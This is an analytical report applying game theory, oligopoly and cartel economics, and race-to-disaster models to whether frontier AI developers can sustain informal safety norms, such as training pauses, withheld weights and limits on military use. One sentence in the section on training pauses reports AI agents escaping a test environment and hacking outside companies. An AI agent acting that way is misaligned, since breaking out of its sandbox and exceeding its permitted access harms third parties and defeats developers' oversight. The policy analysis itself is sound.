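# When informal safety norms hold among a few frontier AI developers

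## What are the informal norms, and who is expected to keep them?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, which only a handful of companies can afford to do. Much of what they do to limit the dangers of their models rests on informal norms, which are shared expectations about conduct, written or unwritten, that no law or contract enforces. Some of these norms are commitments, which are public promises that a company makes about its own conduct and can usually revise alone.

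A company that shows restraint usually gives something up, and its rivals may not do the same. Huamani and Chan point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that any leading developer could in theory slow its work whenever it liked. Competition discourages developers from doing so, as does the prospect of record-breaking stock market listings for Anthropic and OpenAI (OpenAI has postponed its own).

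### The companies

Five companies matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. The other two are Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) calls all of them except Meta the "four biggest AI labs". The leaders of those four all endorsed slower development in September 2026.

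Later that month, a slightly wider group of companies made safety commitments with the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Nvidia differs from the other signatories because it mainly sells the chips they use to train their models. The phrase "morally binding" describes an informal norm well.

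No Chinese company is among the six signers, though several are close behind. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Weights are the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves, and K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, as 闫 (2026) reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*. Once a developer publishes weights, anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. A Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models about four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

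A company that never accepted a norm can still make it harder for others to keep, even though it can't really break the norm itself. If a competitor is only four months behind, the leaders have little time for caution.

### The norms

The record covers five kinds of restraint.

- Staged and documented release: a developer makes a model available step by step (by size, by user group or by function) and publishes a system card, which is a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.
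- Withheld weights: a developer sells access to a model but keeps the trained parameters to itself.
- Safety frameworks: a developer publishes a policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards it must have in place.
- Limits on military use: a developer refuses certain uses to armed forces and security agencies, such as autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.
- Training pauses: a developer stops or delays the training of a more capable model while safety work catches up.

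Some of these are norms only in a loose sense. Moonshot's whole strategy conflicts with withholding weights, and American developers disagree about military work. A company can drop any of the five without breaking a contract with its rivals.

### Two games

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have two standard models for this sort of situation. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma, which most accounts credit to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Here is the game with two AI companies in place of the prisoners, using the payoffs from Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001). Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

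| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the norm | B breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the norm | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A breaks it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the norm, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the norm, A gets 2 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. So A does better by breaking the norm whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore break it and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. The general definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) requires only that the payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: defecting alone (the "temptation"), cooperating together (the "reward"), both defecting (the "punishment") and cooperating alone (the "sucker" payoff). The argument works even if neither player distrusts the other, because each only has to know its own payoffs.

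The stag hunt comes from a remark by Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B keeps the norm | B breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the norm | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A breaks it | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now A does best by matching B, keeping the norm if B keeps it (4 against 3) and breaking it if B breaks it (3 against 0). Both outcomes are stable once the players reach them, and both players prefer the one in which they both keep the norm.

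In the stag hunt, whether A should keep the norm depends on *p*, the chance that B keeps it. Keeping the norm is worth 4*p* on average and breaking it is worth 3, so A should keep it only if *p* is above three quarters. A company that thought its rival equally likely to keep or break the norm would therefore break it. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the norm is worth 1 + 2*p* on average and breaking it is worth 2 + 2*p*, so A is one point worse off for keeping it whatever *p* is, even if B is certain to keep it.

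What it takes to sustain a norm therefore depends on which game the companies are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, assurances don't help, because a company that knows its rivals will keep the norm does best by breaking it. Something has to change the payoffs, such as legal liability or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds (which, as Skyrms shows, can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt). In a stag hunt, a company will keep the norm if it has good enough evidence that the others are keeping it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some solutions to a stag hunt work in a prisoner's dilemma. They name five things that generally help: more trust, more to gain from cooperating together, less to lose from cooperating alone, less to gain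 from exploiting a cooperator, and more to lose if everyone defects.

People in the industry mostly talk as if they were in the harder game. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that no single lab was in a position to slow down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this the classic prisoner's dilemma. But the petition fits either game, because restraint alone is the worst outcome for a company in both tables. The games differ in what a company would do if it were certain that its rivals had stopped, which the petition doesn't address.

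Several authors think the stag hunt is the better model, at least for the race to build systems far more capable than people. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the prisoner's dilemma model, arguing that its supporters understate the risks of racing and overstate what the winner gets. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) assign each side a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing, and call the result a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Both works are about states, and one of the dangers Katzke and Futerman count, a preemptive strike by a rival, doesn't apply to companies.

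*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. Suppose winning the race is worth *W*, a catastrophe would do harm *D*, and whoever builds the system causes a catastrophe with probability *d*. If nobody builds it, everyone gets zero. If a player's rival has paused, the player does better by pausing too whenever *dD* > (1 − *d*)*W*, or equivalently *d* > *W*/(*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a stag hunt when *d* is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. But if the rival is building, the best response is still to build, so even a player who fears catastrophe needs assurance that the rival will pause.

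The sizes of *W* and *D* depend on what the person deciding believes. One commenter objected that for an individual leader, winning might mean escaping death from old age, which would make *W* enormous. The threshold concerns whether to build a dangerous system, so it bears on training pauses. Publishing a system card three weeks late carries a risk of catastrophe far below 10%. The same companies could therefore be in a stag hunt over pauses and a prisoner's dilemma over documentation such as system cards.

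Developers might also be in what game theorists call a deadlock, where each side prefers mutual racing to mutual care. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two who both develop safely earn 1 each. Each round is therefore a deadlock, and only the accumulated risk of disaster makes the whole game a dilemma. Over the whole game, mutual safe play earns each side 59, and mutual unsafe play earns each side 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so racing together is worse for both once the risk passes about 13%. Companies that put the risk lower than that would see no common interest in restraint for a norm to protect.

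Developers may also have different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states of unequal strength and finds conditions under which the leader prefers to pause while the laggard, seeing a small chance to overtake, prefers to race. If that carries over to companies, a norm that suits the front-runner could fail because a company in third or fourth place would rather race.

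### What counts as defection

Askell and colleagues say that a company cooperates when it maintains an acceptable level of investment in developing AI responsibly, and defects when its investment falls below that level. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete on everything else. Because the norms discussed here consist partly of written promises, this report uses "defection" to mean either breaking a norm or rewriting it so that it no longer restrains the company, while others still keep it.

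Developers sometimes clearly break their commitments. OpenAI promised 20% of its secured computing power to a team working on the control of future, much more capable AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that the company never delivered it, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Critics can at least measure compliance when a promise includes a number.

Quiet defection is harder to catch because the company changes its promise before the promise binds. Anthropic had long been known as the most safety-minded of the large developers. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that in 2026 it narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. The change broke no promise, but the revised policy promises delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The promise therefore lapses when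 a rival gets close, which is when delay would most disadvantage Anthropic. The trigger is also the company's own belief about its lead, which outsiders can't inspect.

A company can rewrite a rule without defecting, since it may have learned that a safeguard that made sense for one model is pointless for the next. A fair test seems to be whether the new text permits something that the old text forbade and that the company now has a commercial reason to do. Anthropic's revision plainly loosens the old rule, but whether it was a full defection also depends on whether rivals were keeping a comparable promise at the time.

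Askell and colleagues add that a company can defect unintentionally, by failing to foresee the consequences of investing little in safety. They also write that when an agreement is vague, there may be no clear line between keeping and breaking it, so rivals have nothing definite to respond to.

### When a practice spreads

Optimists about informal norms hope for a ratchet, in which one company makes a change, others copy it because of that company, and none then reverses it. A ratchet can turn upward, adding safety, or downward, removing it. Because AI companies watch each other so closely, other changes are easy to mistake for ratchets, so a case should have to pass three tests: a rival adopted the practice afterwards, the rival did so because of the first company, and the practice survived once it became burdensome.

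Timing is the easiest test to apply, and some cases fail it immediately. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models in autonomous weapons or for domestic surveillance. Axios reported that the Defense Department then cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use. Either way, Anthropic's refusal did not lead its closest rival to turn down the work.

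It is harder to show that one company's practice caused others to adopt it. AI companies answer to the same governments and read about the same accidents, so they can arrive at the same practice without following one another. The six signers of the White House commitment made identical promises after a single roundtable with President Trump, and the White House is the most likely cause. The evidence of influence would be better if a rival credited the first company or adopted the practice without outside pressure.

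A promise to delay a dangerous model requires no sacrifice until a company has such a model ready to sell, so years of compliance before then are weak evidence that the norm is strong enough to survive. For a downward ratchet, the test is whether companies keep the looser practice even after it hurts them, for example through an accident or an exodus of customers.

A practice that makes money can pass the first and last of these tests without any norm behind it. Askell and colleagues list the ordinary commercial reasons for safety: customers who can tell that a product is safer will pay more for it, and unsafe products bring lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. An AI agent that doesn't delete its user's files is a better agent, and rivals will copy whatever prevents the deletions as they would any popular feature. Neither of the two games applies, because the practice is profitable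 whatever the others do.

With other kinds of restraint, a company loses only money or time. It may enter a market late, accept weaker performance, or turn down lucrative work, such as a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties. Buyers do little to reward such restraint if they can't judge the risk or if the harm falls on someone else, as when faulty brakes endanger pedestrians. The worst harms people fear from AI would fall largely on people who aren't customers, so developers earn the least from keeping the norms that guard against those harms.

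It isn't always clear whether a developer's restraint is a sacrifice or serves its own interests. Anthropic's refusal lost it government business, but within days Claude was at the top of Apple's App Store download chart. Withholding weights protects the public from misuse, but it also protects the product of a company that sells access. Moonshot, by contrast, had more demand for K3 than its computing capacity could meet, and it stopped taking new subscriptions after three days. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organizations run the model on their own machines. Withholding them could therefore have greatly reduced Moonshot's reach, whereas a leading American developer loses little by doing so.

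Training pauses come closest to giving a developer nothing in return, since they don't attract customers. But OpenAI paused its training in the summer of 2026 just after discovering that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A developer in that position has its own reasons to stop, whatever its rivals are doing.

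## What does oligopoly theory say about rivals who cannot sign a contract?

The two games above describe a single encounter. AI developers face the same rivals with every new model, so if a company breaks a norm this spring, its rivals may retaliate in the autumn, and that prospect may be enough to deter it. Economists have worked out when it is enough by studying oligopolies, which are markets with only a few sellers. The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma over prices, since each gains by undercutting the others, and courts won't enforce a promise not to. If prices stay high anyway because every seller fears retaliation, economists call it tacit collusion. It need not involve any communication between the companies, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*.

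An AI developer that keeps a safety norm is roughly like a seller that keeps its price high. Each gives up business it could win today, and has a reason to do so only while its rivals do the same.

### How patient the rivals must be

Suppose *n* equal firms share a profit of 1 in every period, so each earns 1/*n*. A firm that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole profit for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, and no firm earns a profit again. The usual reference for this strategy of permanent punishment is Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*.

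Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a firm values the next period's profit against this period's. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next period counts as 90 cents today. Keeping the price up forever is then worth

(1/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / [*n*(1 − δ)],

while cheating is worth 1. Restraint pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

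δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to sustain collusion, three need 0.67 and five need 0.80. Collusion is harder with more firms because each has a smaller share to lose and a cheater has more to take from the others.

These thresholds are easy to meet. Expressed as an interest rate, the limit is 1/(*n* − 1) per period. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate that this is 100% for two firms and 50% for three. For five it is 25%. Hardly any company discounts the future that steeply over a year, let alone a month. If AI developers detected every defection immediately and expected to compete forever, five of them could sustain a norm without being especially patient.

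But they may not spot it at once. Suppose there is a detection lag of *k* periods, meaning that a cheater enjoys the whole profit for *k* periods before its rivals respond. Cheating is now worth (1 − δ^*k*)/(1 − δ), and restraint pays only if

δ^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Lowest discount factor at which restraint pays | Lag of 1 period | Lag of 2 periods | Lag of 4 periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 firms | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
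| 3 firms | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 firms | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

With three firms and a lag of four periods, δ has to be at least the fourth root of two thirds, or about 0.90. If a period is three months, this lag means that companies take a year to find out that a rival has dropped a costly safety test. The condition is less demanding than it looks, because 0.90 a quarter is only 0.67 a year. Delay alone probably wouldn't ruin a norm among companies that expected to compete for decades.

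The bigger problem is that the developers may not expect the contest to last. If it has some chance of ending each period, future profits count for less, because they may never arrive. A company with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 30% chance each year that the contest ends has an effective discount factor of 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, just short of the 0.667 that three firms need to sustain cooperation. Two firms need only 0.50, so they could still cooperate, but not if a defection went unnoticed for two years, because 0.665² is 0.44. A 30% chance per year means the contest lasts a little over three years on average, which some people in the industry would consider a long time.

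One assumption in all this is too pessimistic for AI. A developer that skips a safety test doesn't take every customer from its rivals overnight. The general condition, in the terms of the prisoner's dilemma, is

δ ≥ (temptation − reward) / (temptation − punishment).

With the payoffs in the earlier table, that gives (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 0.50. Suppose instead that five companies each have a fifth of the profit, and a defector can double its share to two fifths before the others retaliate and wipe out all profits. The threshold is then 0.50 rather than 0.80. If the retaliation still leaves the defector with a tenth, the threshold rises to 0.67. Customers who are slow to switch therefore make cheating less tempting, but they also weaken the punishment. For this reason, Ivaldi and colleagues call the overall effect ambiguous when products appeal to different customers.

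A discount factor above the threshold doesn't guarantee restraint. It only turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, so each company still needs assurance that the others will keep the norm. Dal Bó (2007), in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, found that collusive profits fall when the discount factor is volatile, not only when it is low. A startup whose patience depends on its next funding round would therefore be an unreliable partner, even if it were patient on average.

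### Secret cheating and false alarms

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) assumed that oligopolists want to collude and argued that they often can't because they have trouble policing one another. A firm that can secretly break an agreement earns more than one that keeps it, so the agreement is only as strong as its members' ability to detect cheating. In Stigler's example, a rival with a 1% chance of hearing about any one secret price cut has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one when the cheater gives the cut to 100 customers, and is almost certain to hear about one when there are 1,000. Stigler therefore expected collusion to hold against small buyers and fail against large ones, who are worth a secret discount.

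By the same arithmetic, the AI norms that are easiest to police are probably those whose violations many people can see. If a developer removes a safeguard from a chatbot that millions of people use, somebody will notice within days. If it cuts short an internal test, only employees may know. If 20 employees each have an independent 1% chance of revealing it, rivals have about an 18% chance of finding out.

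Stigler also expected cheaters to hide their cheating by changing something other than the price, and to blame "a disobedient subordinate" if rivals caught them. The best evidence of cheating was usually that customers had moved. Even then, a careful cheater could gain a little without arousing suspicion. Stigler calculated how much for a market with three sellers and customers who normally come back 95% of the time. A firm could take extra business from each rival worth about 11% of average sales if there were 20 buyers, and about 2% if there were 400. Where enforcement was weak, he thought a cartel could either keep its price close to the competitive level, so that nobody had much to gain by cheating, or confine itself to areas where it could catch cheaters. For AI developers, that would mean norms that require little or that cover only what outsiders can see.

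Sometimes, though, the evidence points to cheating when there was none. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a friendly dice game. If you expect to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and lose 20, the die may be loaded, or you may be unlucky. If you lose 400 out of 1,000, you will probably stop playing, because bad luck is a much less likely explanation.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model rational firms that can see the market price but not how much their rivals produce. A price may be low because a firm has overproduced or because demand was weak. The firms settle on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time before they go back to restricting output.

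In this model, price wars happen even though no firm ever cheats and every firm knows that. They are necessary because if the firms forgave a low price, sure that it was bad luck, each of them could overproduce and blame the market. Noise therefore hurts the firms even when they all behave. In a simplified version that Ivaldi and colleagues present, two firms face some chance each period that demand vanishes. If that chance is 20%, the discount factor they need to sustain collusion rises from 0.50 to 0.625. If it is above 50%, they can't sustain collusion however patient they are.

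An AI developer faces a similar puzzle when a rival releases a powerful model months ahead of schedule. The rival may have skipped its safety tests, or it may have found a better way to train. Green and Porter's result implies that a burst of racing doesn't prove that anyone broke a norm, or that the norm no longer holds. But it's doubtful how far their model applies to AI, because it assumes a stable industry in which each firm knows its rivals' costs and decides only its output. AI developers can compete in dozens of ways, and their industry changes every few months.

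### The temptation of a boom

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, found that companies are often more tempted to cheat when demand is high than when it is low. A cheater takes a share of an unusually large market now and is punished later, when demand is back to normal. In the version given by Ivaldi and colleagues, demand is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below average, and two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.60 to keep colluding when demand is high, compared with 0.50 if demand were constant. Firms that fall short of 0.60 can lower the collusive price during the boom, which reduces the gain from undercutting it. Rotemberg and Saloner thought this fitted the behavior of American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s.

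A boom here means a temporary peak, whereas steady growth has the opposite effect. If the market grows by 50% every period, two firms need a discount factor of only 0.33, since most of the profit they would lose lies ahead. So it isn't obvious whether the rapid growth of AI strengthens or weakens safety norms. A developer that expects its market to keep doubling has a lot to lose from an all-out race. One that is about to sell shares to the public, or that expects to be ahead for just a few months, is at a peak, and the theory suggests that its promises are then at their weakest. If companies loosened a norm during the peak instead of abandoning it, the result would look a lot like a safety policy with an exception for close competition.

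The evidence that booms cause collusion to break down is mixed. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews dozens of studies of cartels, groups of firms that collude by explicit agreement. One study of legal German cartels before the First World War fits the theory. It found that when prosperity returned, the more successful businessmen tired of the restrictions and tried to get out of them. But another study found that export cartels were more likely to end in downturns their members had expected. A study of 151 British industries found collusion most common where growth was moderate and less common where it was very fast, perhaps because fast growth brings uncertainty and new competitors.

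### Unequal firms, newcomers and vague rules

If the firms are not identical, as assumed so far, a norm can fail because of either the largest or the smallest firm. A firm with a share *s* of the profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s* to keep to the norm, so a company with half the profit needs 0.50 and a company with a tenth needs 0.90. The smaller company needs a higher discount factor because it has little profit to lose by breaking the norm and could gain nearly all the profit in the market.

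Yet Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into market shares, which usually reflect deeper differences in cost or quality. A firm with lower costs or a better product is harder to discipline because it can survive a price war that ruins its rival. A firm with much more capacity than its rival is also harder to discipline. If one of two firms owns three quarters of the industry's capacity, the threshold rises to 0.75 even when they divide the market in the way that best sustains collusion. For AI developers, the closest equivalent to capacity is computing power, and a company with far more of it than anyone else would have little to fear from a race.

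Newcomers weaken restraint even if they never take part in it. They reduce the future profits that a firm would lose to retaliation, while leaving its gain from cheating today unchanged. Suppose there is a 50% chance each period that an entrant competes that period's profit down to zero. Two incumbents then need a discount factor of at least 0.67, instead of 0.50, to sustain restraint, and this threshold approaches 1 as entry becomes certain. Chinese developers that trail by four months and publish their model weights closely resemble this kind of entrant.

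The theory so far concerns whether firms will keep to an understanding, not how they reach one. Farrell, in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects*, stresses that standard game theory assumes a common understanding and doesn't explain it. Firms that can't negotiate need a focal rule, one so obvious that each expects the rest to follow it. "Don't cut the price" is fairly clear when every firm sells the same cement. When products vary, Ivaldi and colleagues note, a firm may not know whether improving its quality or running a Christmas promotion also counts as an attack. This problem is acute for AI developers. Anyone can check whether a company published a system card on the day of release, but a rule like "release only when the safeguards are adequate" leaves each company to decide for itself what it has promised.

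Keeping an agreement clear also takes continued work. Levenstein and Suslow recount how American sugar refiners in the Sugar Institute, a trade association, met every week to settle points that their agreement had left vague and to close off new ways of cheating as members discovered them. A refiner accused of breaking the rules could also argue its innocence before the institute, so few people would call the arrangement tacit.

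### How long real cartels last

Cartels are an imperfect comparison for informal norms because their members talk to each other and often keep detailed records. But cartel members also have no court to enforce their promises, and there are hundreds of cartels to study.

Cartels last longer than Stigler's argument would suggest. Across the large samples in Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey, average lifetimes ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, though many cartels collapsed within a year and others lasted decades. In a separate set of case studies, covering 50 episodes of collusion in 19 industries, the median was 6 years and the mean was 14. Outliers such as the De Beers diamond cartel, which lasted a century before its first breakdown, raise the mean.

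Later studies found similar durations. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, collected data on 524 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. The 490 with known dates lasted 6.15 years on average, with a median of 5.

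Cheating seldom ended cartels. In the case studies, it ended only three of 50 episodes. New competitors ended just over a third, disputes over how to divide the gains about a quarter, war 15%, and legal action a little over 10%. The shares for cheating are higher in the larger samples, from 24% to 59%, but those figures combine cheating with open disagreement. Of the 81 international cartels, only six broke up mainly because of cheating, and even those had lasted 7.7 years on average. In many of the others, members cheated occasionally and the cartel survived.

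The vitamin B6 cartel shows how quickly outsiders can undo an agreement even when its members keep to it. Chinese producers outside the cartel had 3% of the world market in 1991 and 48% in 1993. By the first half of 1994, the members had decided there was no point in continuing.

About a third of the international cartels had a plan for compensating members whose sales fell below their agreed share, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. In the citric acid cartel, for example, a company that sold more than its quota one year had to buy from one that had sold less the next year. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Retaliation may be a symptom of trouble as much as a cause, but the finding still fits poorly with a theory in which the threat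 of punishment alone holds a cartel together. Members of successful cartels seem to have monitored each other closely enough that they rarely had to punish anyone.

Patience matters, as the theory predicts. The American cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high. Interest rates had no clear effect on the international cartels, but those cartels broke up more often when a member was close to bankruptcy. Neither study found a clear effect from ordinary business cycles, which is some evidence against the idea that booms are especially dangerous for cartels.

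All these numbers should be treated with caution. Prosecutors chose most of the recent cases, and they probably never noticed cartels that fell apart within a few months. Almost 80% of the international cartels ended through antitrust action, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted otherwise. Antitrust action might not end a safety norm, though antitrust law could limit how openly developers coordinate. We therefore can't infer that an AI safety norm will last six years, but the lesson that newcomers and quarrels over terms may be bigger threats than secret cheating probably does carry over.

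### Where the analogy fails

Defection on safety is harder to detect than a price cut, because no single number measures safety. A developer may not know how dangerous its own model is, and two honest companies can run different tests and reach different conclusions. A customer with a secret discount often tells other sellers about it, hoping they will match it, but a customer whose AI model has had too little testing may never find out. Cartels could also use sales reports and audits of output. Audits of AI safety would have to measure something much harder to define, so the detection lag could be long, and some defections might never be discovered.

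The cartel model also assumes that the rivals will still be rivals after somebody cheats. In AI, a big enough lead might be permanent, perhaps because the leader's models speed up its own research. Ivaldi and colleagues do allow for a breakthrough that drives the other firm out, but they assume that cheating doesn't change who makes it. The whole purpose of racing is to change that. Let ρ be the chance of a breakthrough each period, *V* its value measured in periods of the whole industry's profit, and *q* the defector's chance of being the one to make it. If the defector keeps that edge, restraint between two firms pays only when

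δ(1 − ρ) − ½ ≥ δρ*V*(*q* − ½).

With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 30% chance of a breakthrough, two firms can hold back as long as their odds of winning stay even. But if the prize is worth ten periods of profit, a firm gains by defecting if that raises its odds from 50% to 56%. If the prize is worth a hundred periods, raising them to 51% is enough. Threats of later retaliation are a weak deterrent, because the winner's rivals will have nothing left to threaten it with.

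Firms that punish a defector with a price war lose money, but shoppers benefit. If AI developers punish a defector by racing, they spend less time on safety themselves, and outsiders bear some of the risk. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that a threat works only if the firms would want to carry it out when the time came. A company that believes racing could end in disaster for everyone, itself included, may prefer to let the defection pass, and a rival that knows this has little to fear. The companies that would race without hesitation are the ones that worry least about the danger, and they have the weakest reasons to keep the norm.

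Racing to punish a rival that broke its word also harms those that kept theirs. And it's hard to undo. In Green and Porter's model, firms return to their earlier restraint when a price war ends, and prices can rise again within months. But developers that race for six months keep the more capable models they built and the knowledge of how to build them.

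## Can fear of a shared disaster keep rivals from racing?

Unlike a price war, an AI disaster could end every developer's profits for good, including those of companies that had no part in causing it. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to hold back, even without a norm. Economists disagree about whether that reason is strong enough to prevent a race. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what rivals can see and whether they can respond.

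### A single race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

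A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win, but also more likely to win with an AI that causes a disaster. The teams settle where none would gain by changing its own safety level alone. If they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), or 1 if that exceeds 1. Safety therefore tends to fall as the number of teams or the enmity between them (*e*) grows. It tends to rise with µ, because capability then counts for more than cutting corners.

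Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk of disaster because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level, which is its chance of avoiding disaster, equals its lead divided by enmity (*e*). With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70%.

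Extra teams nearly always raise the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. This effect is small and limited to a special case. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) They also find that above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

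Fear of disaster leads to some precautions in a single race, and without it no team would take any. But each team chooses only once, so nobody can reward a careful rival or punish a careless one.

### What a shared loss does to trust

Askell and colleagues list five conditions for cooperation, which are easier to apply when tied to payoffs. Let *a* be what a company gets if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. As before, *p* is the chance that its rival cooperates. Each condition changes one of these values. The right-hand column shows what happens if either company's racing could destroy both.

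| Condition | What it means | Effect of a shared disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | *p* is high | Helps if each knows the other is afraid |
| Shared upside | *a* is high | None, since nobody is racing |
| Low exposure | *b* is not too low | Hurts: a careful company suffers from its rival's disaster |
| Low advantage | *c* is low | Helps: the defector suffers too |
| Shared downside | *d* is low | Helps |

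In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 3, 1, 4 and 2. Now suppose that if either company races, both lose 2 points on average to the risk of disaster. The payoffs become 3, −1, 2 and 0, which makes the game a stag hunt. A company should keep the norm if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If the expected loss is 10 points instead of 2, this threshold falls to 10%.

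But it never reaches zero. A company that is certain its rival will race is one point worse off for holding back, whether the disaster takes away 2 points or 2,000, because it bears the same loss even if it holds back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) presents a much more pessimistic model. In it, the race is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and each side assumes that the other is speeding up. The harm from a catastrophe then appears on both sides of the decision and cancels out. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe widens the range of cases in which rivals deploy a system with negative expected value, and that smaller disasters wouldn't slow them down either. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that restraint can be stable if the risk outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because their model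 covers the choice made before the race begins.

It seems to matter more whether one company's decision to stop can change what its rival does. If it can't, the loss from a disaster cancels out of the decision, as Tan describes. If it can, stopping lowers the risk, and the worse the disaster would be, the stronger the reason to stop. Tan's assumptions look too strong for today's market, because developers that release a new model every few months see something of each other's pace, and several stay in business without being first. The assumptions might fit the last months before a decisive breakthrough.

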